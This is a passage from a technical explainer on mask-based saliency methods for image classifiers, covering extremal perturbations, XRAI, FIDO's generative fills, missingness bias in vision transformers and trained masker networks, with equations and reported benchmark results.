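The text describes a kernel that is flat in the middle and then decays, but this one grows. At $z = 3$ it equals 2.72, which violates the condition that the kernel stay between 0 and 1. With a minus sign in the exponent it would be 0.37. The code settles the question of the sign, though its numbers differ as well. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the kernel is

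$$k(z) = \exp\big(-2\max\{0,\, z-0.5\}^2\big)$$

With the default width of 21 pixels, a single cell with value 1 produces a spot that stays at 1 for 10.5 pixels in every direction and falls to one half at about 23 pixels. The part above one half covers about 3% of a 224 × 224 image. A sharper mask could show only a bird's beak with far fewer pixels, so an extremal mask does not rule out smaller regions that smooth masks cannot isolate.

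### The search and its settings

Blurring the image again for every mask would be slow, so the program first prepares a pyramid, a stack of copies with increasing amounts of blur. For each pixel, it mixes the two copies closest to the mask value. The released code uses eight copies with blur widths from 0 to 20 pixels. A mask value of 0.5 is halfway between the copies with widths of 8.6 and 11.4 pixels, so the edited pixel is the average of the two.

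The search for each area goes as follows:

1. Start with every cell at 1, so that the whole image is visible.
2. Enlarge and smooth the grid, then blur the image through the resulting mask.
3. Run the classifier and subtract the weighted area loss from the class score.
4. Update the grid by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.
5. Repeat for 1,600 steps. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 300 and doubles after one third and again after two thirds of the steps.

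Finding masks for six areas takes 9,600 updates per photograph, compared with 300 in a 2017 run, although a program can process the areas in parallel.

Facebook's code takes 800 steps by default and multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.0035 after each one, so $\lambda$ ends at about 4,900 instead of 1,200. It also flips the edited image horizontally on every other step, presumably for the same reason that the 2017 method shifts it. The code measures area on a canvas slightly larger than the image, so a mask can extend past the image's edge. For a 224 × 224 image, the canvas is 260 × 260, and a nominal 10% mask that lies entirely inside the image covers about 13.5% of it. Comparisons of area between implementations need to account for this.

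The constraint and smooth masks remove the weights that traded score against size and roughness. Fong and colleagues write that this removes all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimisation, but the maximum blur, the kernel's width and the number of steps still have to be chosen.

The masks do look steadier than those from 2017. In the supplement's side-by-side examples, the new masks can mark several separate animals, while the old ones form a single connected region and sometimes miss the object altogether. But the new masks explain VGG16 and the old ones GoogLeNet, so some of the differences may come from the networks.

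### Scores that rise with area, and scores that overshoot

Computing masks at several areas can show which parts of an object matter most to the classifier. Masks that kept 5% of the image showed the fretboard of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant, and masks that kept 20% showed more complete objects. The classifier's score can also be plotted against the area, as Karimzadeh and colleagues later did for masks with a single smooth outline.

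Fong and colleagues expected the best score to rise with area, because hiding evidence should lower the classifier's confidence. They checked this on the ImageNet validation images by comparing every pair of areas below $a^*$. In 98.45% of the images, the larger mask always scored at least as high as the smaller one. They conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily.

The test is easier to pass than it seems from this percentage. If it used the paper's six standard areas, an image with an $a^*$ of 10% has only one smaller area, so there is nothing to compare. An image with an $a^*$ of 20% has one pair, 5% and 10%. Images with an $a^*$ of 5%, 10% or 20% make up 47 of the 58 examples in the supplement.

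Above $a^*$ the pattern often cannot hold. In the paper's worked example, a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Keeping 100% gives the original score, so the score must fall somewhere between the two. In *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, Vedaldi (2019) suggests that the masked image scores higher because hiding the background "may overdrive the network".

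This overshoot affects the meaning of $a^*$, because the extremal region can leave out evidence that the network used in the original photograph. Suppose the evidence for "porcupine" adds 24 to the raw score and the background subtracts 4, giving 20. A mask that hides the background can then reach the target with only 20 of the 24 points. In the porcupine example, the deletion curve is a second check. Blurring the best region of about 20% lowered the score roughly as far as blurring the entire image, so little evidence remained outside that region.

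Fong and colleagues also allow the target $f_0$ to be a fraction of the original score. In the invented example, a target of 90% would reduce $a^*$ from 20% to 10%. But fractions of raw scores have no fixed meaning. Adding 100 to the raw score of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the 90% target from 18 to 108. That is 8 in the old units, so the 5% mask would now meet it. Using the full original score as the target avoids this problem.

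Even if the class's raw score reaches its original value, the network may not still rank that class first, because another class's score may now be higher. Facebook's code has a contrastive option for this case, which subtracts the highest score of any other class.

### Pointing at objects

The pointing game needs a single highest point, and a mask made almost entirely of zeros and ones does not have one. Fong and colleagues therefore added up the masks for four areas and blurred the sum. They used areas from 2.5% to 20% for PASCAL VOC and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, where the objects are smaller. The preprint gives these accuracies on all images, with results for RISE and extremal perturbations averaged over three runs:

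| Accuracy (%) | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient map | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | **54.2** | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 | **90.7** | 49.7 | **58.5** |
| Extremal perturbations | **88.0** | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

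Extremal perturbations came first only on VOC with VGG16. Grad-CAM did better on COCO with VGG16, and Grad-CAM and contrastive excitation backpropagation both did better with ResNet50. Extremal perturbations beat RISE in all four combinations of dataset and network, and they were far more competitive than the 2017 masks.

The conference version used the hybrid game, which also rewards a low score when the region is hidden, and reported 88.7%, 86.3%, 53.4% and 55.7% in the same order. The method's accuracy on VOC with ResNet50 is 2.6 points lower there than in the preprint. This difference is larger than the gap between the method and Grad-CAM in the table, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. They are also weak evidence about extremality, because the test evaluates a blurred stack of masks and never uses $a^*$.

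The comparisons used TorchRay, a library that Fong and colleagues released with the paper and that Fong and Vedaldi mainly developed. It contains several saliency methods, with the data sets and code for testing them, so that others can reproduce published results. Facebook Research archived the library in September 2021 and made it read-only. An issue still open at the time concerns a bug in the pointing-game evaluation of contrastive excitation backpropagation, so the figures for that method may need rechecking.

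### XRAI: growing a region step by step

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) also produces regions of a chosen area, but builds them one segment at a time. It first divides the image into segments at six scales, so the segments overlap. It then computes integrated gradients from a black and a white reference image, which avoids the problem with black pixels in the crow example. It starts with an empty region and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area. In a photograph of two goldfinches, it selected one bird by 3% of the image and both by 10%.

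Each XRAI region contains all the smaller ones, so the result is a true ranking. The best masks of different sizes need not fit inside one another. Suppose an image has three equal segments with these invented scores:

| Segments kept | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the best single segment is A, but the best pair is B and C. A procedure that starts with A and never drops it cannot find that pair. Searching separately at each area can find it, but the resulting masks do not rank the segments. Fong and colleagues describe their series of masks as sorting information by importance, which is justified only when the smaller masks lie inside the larger ones.

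Fong prefers extremal perturbations because they consider a wide range of free-form masks, whereas XRAI can only combine segments and never revises a choice. She suggests that the segments also prevent artefacts. XRAI chooses its regions by adding up attributions, without running the classifier on them, so there is no direct evidence that its region of a given size preserves the score.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the same problem with greedy rankings. Its method, TRACE, searches directly for the best set of $k$ image regions. It samples many such sets, keeps those with the highest scores and makes their regions more likely in the next round. In one example with a model that answers questions about images, starting a ranking from the TRACE set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. The paper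 describes the set as the best one found within a limited budget, "not a certified global optimum", a description that would also fit $m_a$.

### Masks over channels

Fong and colleagues also applied the area constraint to a layer inside GoogLeNet instead of the input image. The layer has 528 channels, each a 14 × 14 feature map. The mask has one value per channel, which multiplies the entire map, and the rest of the network computes the class score from the result. "Area" here means the number of channels kept, from 1 to 528. Channels have no spatial order, so this version does not smooth the mask. The search takes 300 steps, with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150.

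For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, 25 channels were enough to reach the original score. A list of 25 channel numbers means nothing to a human reader, so Fong and colleagues turned it into a picture by feature inversion. They searched for an image $I$ whose feature maps match the selected ones as strongly as possible:

$$I^* = \underset{I}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \big\langle m_{a^*} \odot A(x),\ A(I) \big\rangle$$

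Here $A(x)$ is the stack of feature maps for the photograph, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. A second inversion omits the mask for comparison, and whatever disappears from the masked version presumably depended on the other channels. Fong and colleagues also averaged the masks over all validation images of a class and found channels that matter for the class in general, such as channel 124 for African elephants.

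These pictures are harder to interpret than a mask over pixels. Vedaldi warns that inversions also reflect the method's assumptions about what natural images look like, so a convincing detail may come from those assumptions rather than from the network.

The class labels in the supplement's examples do not match the photographs, which raises another doubt. The first validation image appears as a sea snake elsewhere in the supplement but is labelled "chain mail" here, and one caption mentions porcupines and a harvester although none of its pictures is labelled as either. The mistake may affect only the labels. But if the search also used the wrong classes, its target scores were for objects that were not in the pictures, and very few channels might be enough to reach those scores. That could explain why at least 17 of the 42 masks keep only one channel.

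Removing a channel here means setting it to zero, which may create a combination of feature maps that no photograph would produce. Fong recommends trying other reference values, including generated ones.

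## What replaces the removed pixels

A grey patch that hides part of a photograph also adds a new feature to it, and the classifier may respond to that feature. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example in which ResNet50 assigned "freight car" a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of one. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out much of the background and left the car in view. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the background matters far more than the car.

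Blur has the opposite fault, because it can leave too much information in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, using the 2017 method's blur width of 10 pixels, the average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32.

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the removed pixels with content that could plausibly have been there. Its method, FIDO, searches for a mask while a generative network fills in the pixels the mask removes.

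### The average score over plausible replacements

Let $x_r$ be the removed pixels and $x_{\setminus r}$ the pixels that remain. FIDO's target is the classifier's expected output when only the remaining pixels are known:

$$P_c(x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[P_c(x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big]$$

The distribution $p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})$ describes how likely each possible fill for the removed pixels is, given the rest of the image. This distribution is unknown, so a generative model $p_G$ approximates it. The program samples fills from the model, runs the classifier on each completed image and averages the results.

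Suppose a classifier gives "drake" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a duck on a pond. With some invented scores, the two kinds of replacement might compare like this:

| Region removed | Grey fill | Four generated fills | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch of water | 0.45 | 0.91, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The beak | 0.30 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The whole duck | 0.12 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.01 |

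Covering a patch of the water with grey halves the score, but this doesn't show whether the missing water or the added grey caused the drop. The generated fills show that the classifier doesn't need this particular patch of water, since other water works just as well. But all four fills contain water, so they can't show whether the classifier would still recognise a duck on grass.

Three of the beak fills restored a drake's beak, and one gave the bird a different beak. The mean of 0.71 therefore depends both on how much the classifier relies on the beak and on how reliably the generator infers the right beak from the rest of the bird.

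### FIDO's search over random masks

An inpainting network, which fills holes in images, needs to know exactly which pixels are missing. A mask value of 0.4 does not tell it. FIDO therefore uses masks $z$ that contain only zeros and ones, and optimises the probability $\theta_u$ that each pixel $u$ stays visible:

$$q_\theta(z) = \prod_u \theta_u^{z_u}(1-\theta_u)^{1-z_u}, \qquad \Phi(x;z) = z \odot x + (1-z) \odot \hat x, \qquad \hat x \sim p_G(\hat x \mid \text{visible pixels})$$

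The finished map of $\theta$ is the saliency map. Chang and others had already combined a distribution over masks with generated pixels in 2017, but Fong notes that they demonstrated this only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

FIDO measures the score in log-odds, $s_c = \log P_c - \log(1-P_c)$, which keep changing when a probability is close to 1. A fall from 0.9997 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds from 8.1 to 6.9. The deletion and preservation games become

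$$L_{\text{del}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[s_c(\Phi(x;z)) + \lambda\|1-z\|_1\big], \qquad L_{\text{pres}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[-s_c(\Phi(x;z)) + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

and the search minimises one of them. The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round, which contradicts its own formula for the edited image.

A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient with respect to $\theta$. FIDO gets around this with the Concrete distribution, which replaces each on/off choice with a number that is usually very close to 0 or 1:

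$$\tilde z_u = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\ell_u/T)}, \qquad \ell_u = \log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{\varepsilon_u}{1-\varepsilon_u}$$

Here $\varepsilon_u$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a temperature, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.1. If $\theta_u = 0.7$, a draw of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.9998 and a draw of 0.2 gives 0.0045. At a temperature of 1, the same draws give 0.70 and 0.37. The gradients are slightly biased because they are computed for the softened masks rather than the on/off masks.

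The search starts with $\theta = 0.5$ everywhere and takes 300 steps. At each step the program draws a batch of masks, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and updates $\theta$. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor results, probably because the gradients were too noisy. FIDO still needs some of the 2017 safeguards to keep the map smooth, namely a coarse 56 × 56 grid and a small total variation penalty. One image takes about a minute on a graphics card.

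Chang and colleagues filled the removed pixels using an existing inpainting network, Contextual Attention GAN (DeepFill-v1). They used the preservation game for their main experiments because they found more artefacts in the deletion game. To lower the score for one class, an edit only has to raise the score for any of the other 999, whereas few accidental patterns raise the score for a particular class.

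### Generated fills against blur, mean colour and noise

Chang and colleagues compared six replacements by running FIDO with each on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet. They measured the localisation error, as in the tests of the 2017 masks, and the "saliency metric". To compute this metric, they cropped each image to the tightest box around the selected region, enlarged the crop to full size and ran the classifier on it. If the box covers a share $a$ of the image and the class gets probability $P_c$, the metric is $\log\max(a, 0.05) - \log P_c$. A box that covers 20% of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39.

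| Replacement | Localisation error | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | **46.7%** | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention GAN | 57.0% | **−0.021** |

The crop contains no replaced pixels, so the saliency metric does not directly favour any of the replacements. Human-drawn boxes around the objects scored 0.392, worse than the boxes from the strongest generator. That generator also had the highest localisation error. Chang and colleagues did not expect its compact masks to match large annotated boxes, and the two results are compatible if the masks cover only the most distinctive part of each object.

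Filling removed pixels with the average of the visible pixels in a 15 × 15 window beat mean colour, blur and noise on both measures. Some of the benefit of generated fills may therefore come from matching the surrounding colours, which doesn't require a powerful generator.

Chang and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance and filled the gaps with the GAN. On 1,533 images, FIDO with GAN fills needed the fewest pixels removed to suppress the class. They acknowledge that this test uses the same generator as the best-performing method, but the versions with the autoencoder and the local average also beat the older replacements.

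Using generated fills was not enough to get a good saliency score. When Chang and colleagues combined the GAN with the 2017 search, they had to choose a threshold below which a soft mask value counted as "missing". The saliency metric on 1,000 images ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, while FIDO had a better score of −0.092 on the same images.

### When the generator restores the evidence

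Even a perfect generator can lead to a misleading mask. Suppose again that a classifier meant to tell cows from camels responds only to the background, and that 95% of cow photographs show a meadow. If a mask keeps the cow and hides everything else, a perfect generator paints a meadow 95% of the time, so the expected output for "cow" is 0.95. The preservation game could therefore select the cow, although the classifier ignores it. The deletion game would miss the meadow, because the visible cow leads the generator to paint another one.

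The value 0.95 correctly describes what the visible pixels imply about the classifier's output, which is what FIDO measures. Someone who could see only the cow would be right to predict that the classifier will probably output "cow". But a reader of the saliency map will usually take it to show which pixels the classifier uses.

These masks sometimes still include context. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO also marked part of the net around the fish. Whether the background appears in a mask depends on how well the generator can infer it from the rest of the picture.

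Real generators can also restore the removed object, as in the earlier example of the network that detects smiles. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) removed three rose hips from a photograph along superpixel boundaries, which left thin edges of the fruit visible outside the mask. The inpainting network LaMa used these edges to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the removed region by 8 pixels hid the edges, so LaMa filled the gap with background, and the probability of the class dropped sharply.

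A wider margin also hides more of the neighbouring regions. On 100 ImageNet images, the average saliency metric (lower is better) was −1.766 without a margin, −1.816 with 3 pixels and −1.692 with 8. The 8-pixel margin, which removed the rose hips, was slightly worse on average than no margin.

### Inpainting in older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well different replacements remove an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the results. It had classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

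| Replacement for the bird | Blur | Grey | Inpainting | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images still classified correctly | 26.4% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more evidence than blur or grey, which leave the bird's outline visible. Noise also leaves the outline visible but produced the lowest accuracy. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the evidence is gone or the replacement pixels caused the errors.

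They then added DeepFill-v1 to sliding occlusion, LIME and a simplified version of the 2017 method. The simplified version drops both penalties and the random shifts. It starts from the untouched image and, at each step, removes the two mask cells with the largest gradients, until the class probability reaches the level of chance. The results below are for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and lower is better in every column:

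| Method | Localisation error, original | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion score, original | Deletion score, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified 2017 method | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The 2017 method had a localisation error of 29.4%, so nearly all of the improvement to 24.0% came from simplifying the search. The gains in the deletion score are better evidence for inpainting, because the deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour instead of inpainting them. The paper states that its simplified method with inpainting beat all the others on this test, but in its results LIME with inpainting has the lowest score.

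LIME's edited images help explain the gains. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of them from 200 photographs. The classifier's top label for about a fifth of the greyed-out images was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With inpainting, the top labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. LIME's linear model can learn little from edits if many of them get the same irrelevant label.

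Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about which of the two games to use. DeepFill-v1 was trained to fill holes from the surrounding scene, as the deletion game requires when it removes an object. The preservation game often requires the network to invent a whole scene around an object. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with 50 bird photographs, feathers and beaks appeared in the background. Their method also outscored FIDO on localisation and deletion, but the two methods differ in search as well as in game, so the scores do not show which game is better.

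### Newer inpainters and diffusion models

The quality of these older fills is doubtful. Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how closely LIME's edited images resemble real photographs. It compares the statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of images, and a lower value means a closer match. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa, 30.5 when each superpixel was filled with its mean colour, and 56.5 with DeepFill. LIME hides many superpixels at once, which makes filling them harder than filling a single hole, and under these conditions DeepFill did worse than flat colour.

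In tests by Lindl and colleagues, explanations were less repeatable with the more realistic fills, LaMa and DeepFill, than with mean colour. They ran each method ten times per image and measured how well the superpixel rankings agreed, where 1 means complete agreement. Mean colour scored 0.889, LaMa 0.852 and DeepFill 0.723. They suggest this is because the realistic fill for one superpixel depends on which others are missing. Agarwal and Nguyen had found that DeepFill made explanations more repeatable, but they compared it with grey instead of mean colour, used a different classifier, and edited half as many images per explanation.

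Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, produce better fills than LaMa but take much longer. LIME typically needs about 1,000 edited images per explanation, so Lindl and colleagues ruled out diffusion. Even with LaMa, an explanation took 12 seconds, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME. So far, researchers have mostly used diffusion where a few edits are enough. According to Lindl and colleagues, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to replace or remove objects and backgrounds in drone images.

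Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, compare saliency maps by using Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10% to 50% of the image that each map ranks highest. The text prompt is the name of the classifier's second-choice class, and a map succeeds if the classifier then switches to that class. Real saliency maps often did no better than random ones when the pixels were deleted, blurred or replaced with the mean colour, but the repainting test clearly separated the two.

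This test may not measure what the removed pixels contributed. If the program paints a cat over a dog's head, it removes evidence for "dog" and adds evidence for "cat", and either change might switch the label. Cohen and colleagues limit the repainted area to 50% because Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object when the area is larger. They also had to leave out classes that it cannot draw reliably.

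In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) let the classifier guide the inpainting within a region that the user selects. If this succeeds, some realistic content in the region can change the classifier's decision. FIDO's average could still be high for the same region, because such content may be rare.

### Removing patches without replacing them

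A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, but a vision transformer can process an image with parts missing. It cuts the image into patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can delete a patch by leaving out its token.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared a ResNet50 with a small vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. When half the patches were missing, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. It also changed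 its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. The transformer kept its original prediction far more often, and when it changed, the new class was usually related.

Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Other colours gave similar results, and blur reduced the bias without eliminating it. The transformer did much better than the ResNet even when patches were blacked out, and dropping the tokens instead improved its results further.

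The bias can make a good explanation look useless. Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest for the ResNet, and its predictions changed about as fast as when they blacked out random patches. They got the same result for masks from a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method that fades patches to black. The ResNet reacts strongly to black patches wherever they are, and the test uses black patches, so the result does not show that the masks were wrong. It is also little evidence about the standard 2017 masks, which use blur. For the transformer with dropped tokens, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest for that model changed predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

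The 2017 method's gradient-based search for an optimised mask does not work directly with token dropping, because the search relies on intermediate values and a token is either present or absent.

The benefit may also depend on the images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured how far removing patches shifts the frequency of each predicted class, where 0 means no shift. On one of their three sets of medical images, the shift for a vision transformer was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with the mean colour and 0.150 when they blocked the network's access to the removed patches. Their correction, which leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear function to its raw scores, reduced the shift to 0.009. They fitted the function so that predictions for edited images match those for the originals.

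But some of this shift may be legitimate. If the removed patches contain the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction for what remains. Sridhar and colleagues found a shift towards "healthy" even when they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Still, their correction is fitted to restore the original prediction whether or not the evidence for it is visible, so it could cancel part of the effect a mask is supposed to measure.

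### What a mask means under each replacement

The same outline on the same photograph supports a different claim for each replacement. For the deletion game, the claims are:

| Replacement | What the mask says about the score | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour or noise | It collapses when this colour or noise covers the region | The classifier may respond to the patch itself |
| Blur | It collapses when the region loses its fine detail | Colours and rough shapes remain |
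| Plausible generated content | It collapses on average over content that fits the rest of the image | The generator may restore the evidence from context |
| Content steered towards another class | Some realistic content in the region changes the decision | The new content adds evidence of its own |
| Dropped tokens | It collapses when the network receives nothing from these patches | The network may still handle missing patches badly |

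In the preservation game, both the kept region and the replacement affect the classifier's score. Blur leaves colours around the kept region, and these contribute to the score. A generative model adds whatever it can infer from the kept region, including a background that the mask leaves out, and this content also contributes. A constant colour adds no such information, but the classifier can then use the outline of the kept region as evidence.

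## Networks trained to produce the mask

Searching for a new mask for every image is slow. An extremal perturbation takes thousands of classifier runs, and FIDO takes about a minute per photograph. A masker network instead learns in advance, from many images, which masks preserve or destroy a classifier's score. It then produces a mask for a new image in a single pass.

### One rule for every image

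Let $L(m; x)$ be the objective of a mask search, such as the class score plus penalties for size and roughness. A search minimises it for one image, while training a masker $M_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ minimises its average over $n$ images:

$$m^*(x) = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ L(m; x), \qquad \theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(M_\theta(x_i);\, x_i)$$

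Researchers call the second approach amortised explanation, because it spreads the cost of one training run over all later explanations.

This is the fullest form of the meta-predictor idea. The average is the empirical risk from Fong and Vedaldi's formula, now taken over different photographs. The trained masker is a single rule that predicts, for any image, that the classifier's score will stay high if only the marked region is visible and collapse if that region is hidden. Researchers can test this rule on held-out photographs, as they would any other predictor. A mask optimised for one photograph cannot be tested this way, because the search has already tried the edit whose effect the mask predicts.

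A masker can't achieve a lower average on its training images than a perfect search would:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(M_\theta(x_i); x_i)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_m L(m; x_i)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) therefore describes a masker's output as an approximate solution. But using the same weights for every image may also reduce artefacts, because many artefacts depend on the details of one photograph, and a network that produces masks for thousands of photographs cannot easily learn a separate artefact for each.

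### Dabkowski and Gal's masker

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, hoped for this benefit, but acknowledged that a masker could in theory still learn artefacts. They called the region sought in the preservation game the smallest sufficient region, and the one sought in the deletion game the smallest destroying region. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed little more than the whiskers and part of the face of one seal, which was enough for over 90% confidence. The destroying region was much larger and covered nearly all the evidence of seals.

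They wanted a mask that worked as both, so their loss has four terms:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 TV(m) + \lambda_2 A(m) - \log P_c(\Phi(x;m)) + \lambda_3 P_c(\Phi(x;1-m))^{\lambda_4}$$

$TV(m)$ is the total variation, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and $A(m)$ is the average mask value. The third term is low when the classifier recognises the class from the kept region, and the last is low when it gives the class a low probability without that region. For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal set $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$. Because the exponent $\lambda_4$ is small, the last term still falls noticeably when an already low probability drops further. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the term by 1.25, compared with 0.45 if the exponent were 1.

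The other two weights are $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-3}$. If the loss were computed as written, keeping the whole image would add only 0.001, while one sharp edge 50 pixels long would add 500, so the code presumably scales these two terms differently.

The masker is a U-Net, a network that reduces an image to coarse features and then enlarges them again, adding finer detail at each step. It receives an image and a class, and computes the mask as follows:

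1. A ResNet50 that has already learned the ImageNet classes computes features at five scales. Its weights stay fixed. The coarsest features form a grid 32 times smaller than the image in each direction.
2. The class selector, a learned vector $C_s$ for each class $s$, filters this grid. The features $X_{ij}$ at each position become $X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^T C_s)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Positions that do not match the class fade out.
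3. Further layers repeatedly double the resolution and combine the result with the ResNet50 features of the same scale.
4. The last layer outputs two numbers per position, and the mask value is $|C_0|/(|C_0|+|C_1|)$. For example, outputs of 3 and −1 give 0.75. The program then enlarges the mask to the size of the image.

When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class during training, the masker ignored the selector and marked whatever object dominated the picture. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, so that an empty mask was the best response. They also chose the replacement content at random, using a heavy blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, to make it harder for the masker to exploit the quirks of one replacement.

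"Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers" (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes separate masking networks for the classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet50, trained on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. Each network could process more than 100 images per second on a standard graphics card.

### What the scores for this masker measure

Dabkowski and Gal introduced the saliency metric to evaluate the masks, and Chang and colleagues later used it to compare replacement content. The metric crops the image to a box around the marked region, which avoids artefacts from the mask's edges. Lower scores are better, and a score is low when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the class from the crop alone. A box that covers 30% of the image and gets a probability of 0.6 scores −0.69, while a box that covers 10% and gets only 0.3 scores −1.10. A good score can therefore come from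 a small box as well as from well-preserved evidence.

The results for GoogLeNet were:

| Region | Localisation error | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |
| Central box, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Gradient map | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Masker | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Boxes drawn by annotators | 0.0% | 0.284 |

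The masker also had a lower localisation error than the 2017 masks (43.1%), and its error was close to that of a network trained on marked object positions (34.3%).

These results show that the masker finds objects well. They are weaker evidence that it describes GoogLeNet, because the masker contains a ResNet50 that could already recognise the same classes. The maskers for GoogLeNet and ResNet50 produced very similar masks, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. The two classifiers may use the same evidence, or the masks may mainly reflect the features the maskers share. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a masker from random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and its masks looked clear. Clear masks therefore do not require a pretrained network, but the pretrained network could still have influenced the ImageNet results. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their masker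 may have its own biases.

After training, the masker no longer uses the classifier. Replacing GoogLeNet's weights with random ones, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test, would not change the masks until the masker was retrained.

### Masks for one classifier or for any classifier

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, wanted a mask to cover all the evidence in an image that any good classifier could use. In their example, every picture in a data set consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy, so a masker trained for either classifier would mark only half the evidence.

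Their masker therefore learns from many classifiers. It maximises the average over classifiers $f$ of

$$S(M, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[ H\big(f(x_i \odot (1 - M(x_i)))\big) - \lambda \|M(x_i)\|_1 \Big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and cat, and removing the marked region changes the output to 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. A term that penalised only the probability of "dog" would be small, as if the mask had succeeded. But the entropy is also low, at 0.20 out of a maximum of 1.10, because the remaining pixels still look like a particular animal. Żołna and colleagues chose entropy to avoid masks that only change the predicted class from one breed of dog to another.

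Training alternates between the classifier and the masker:

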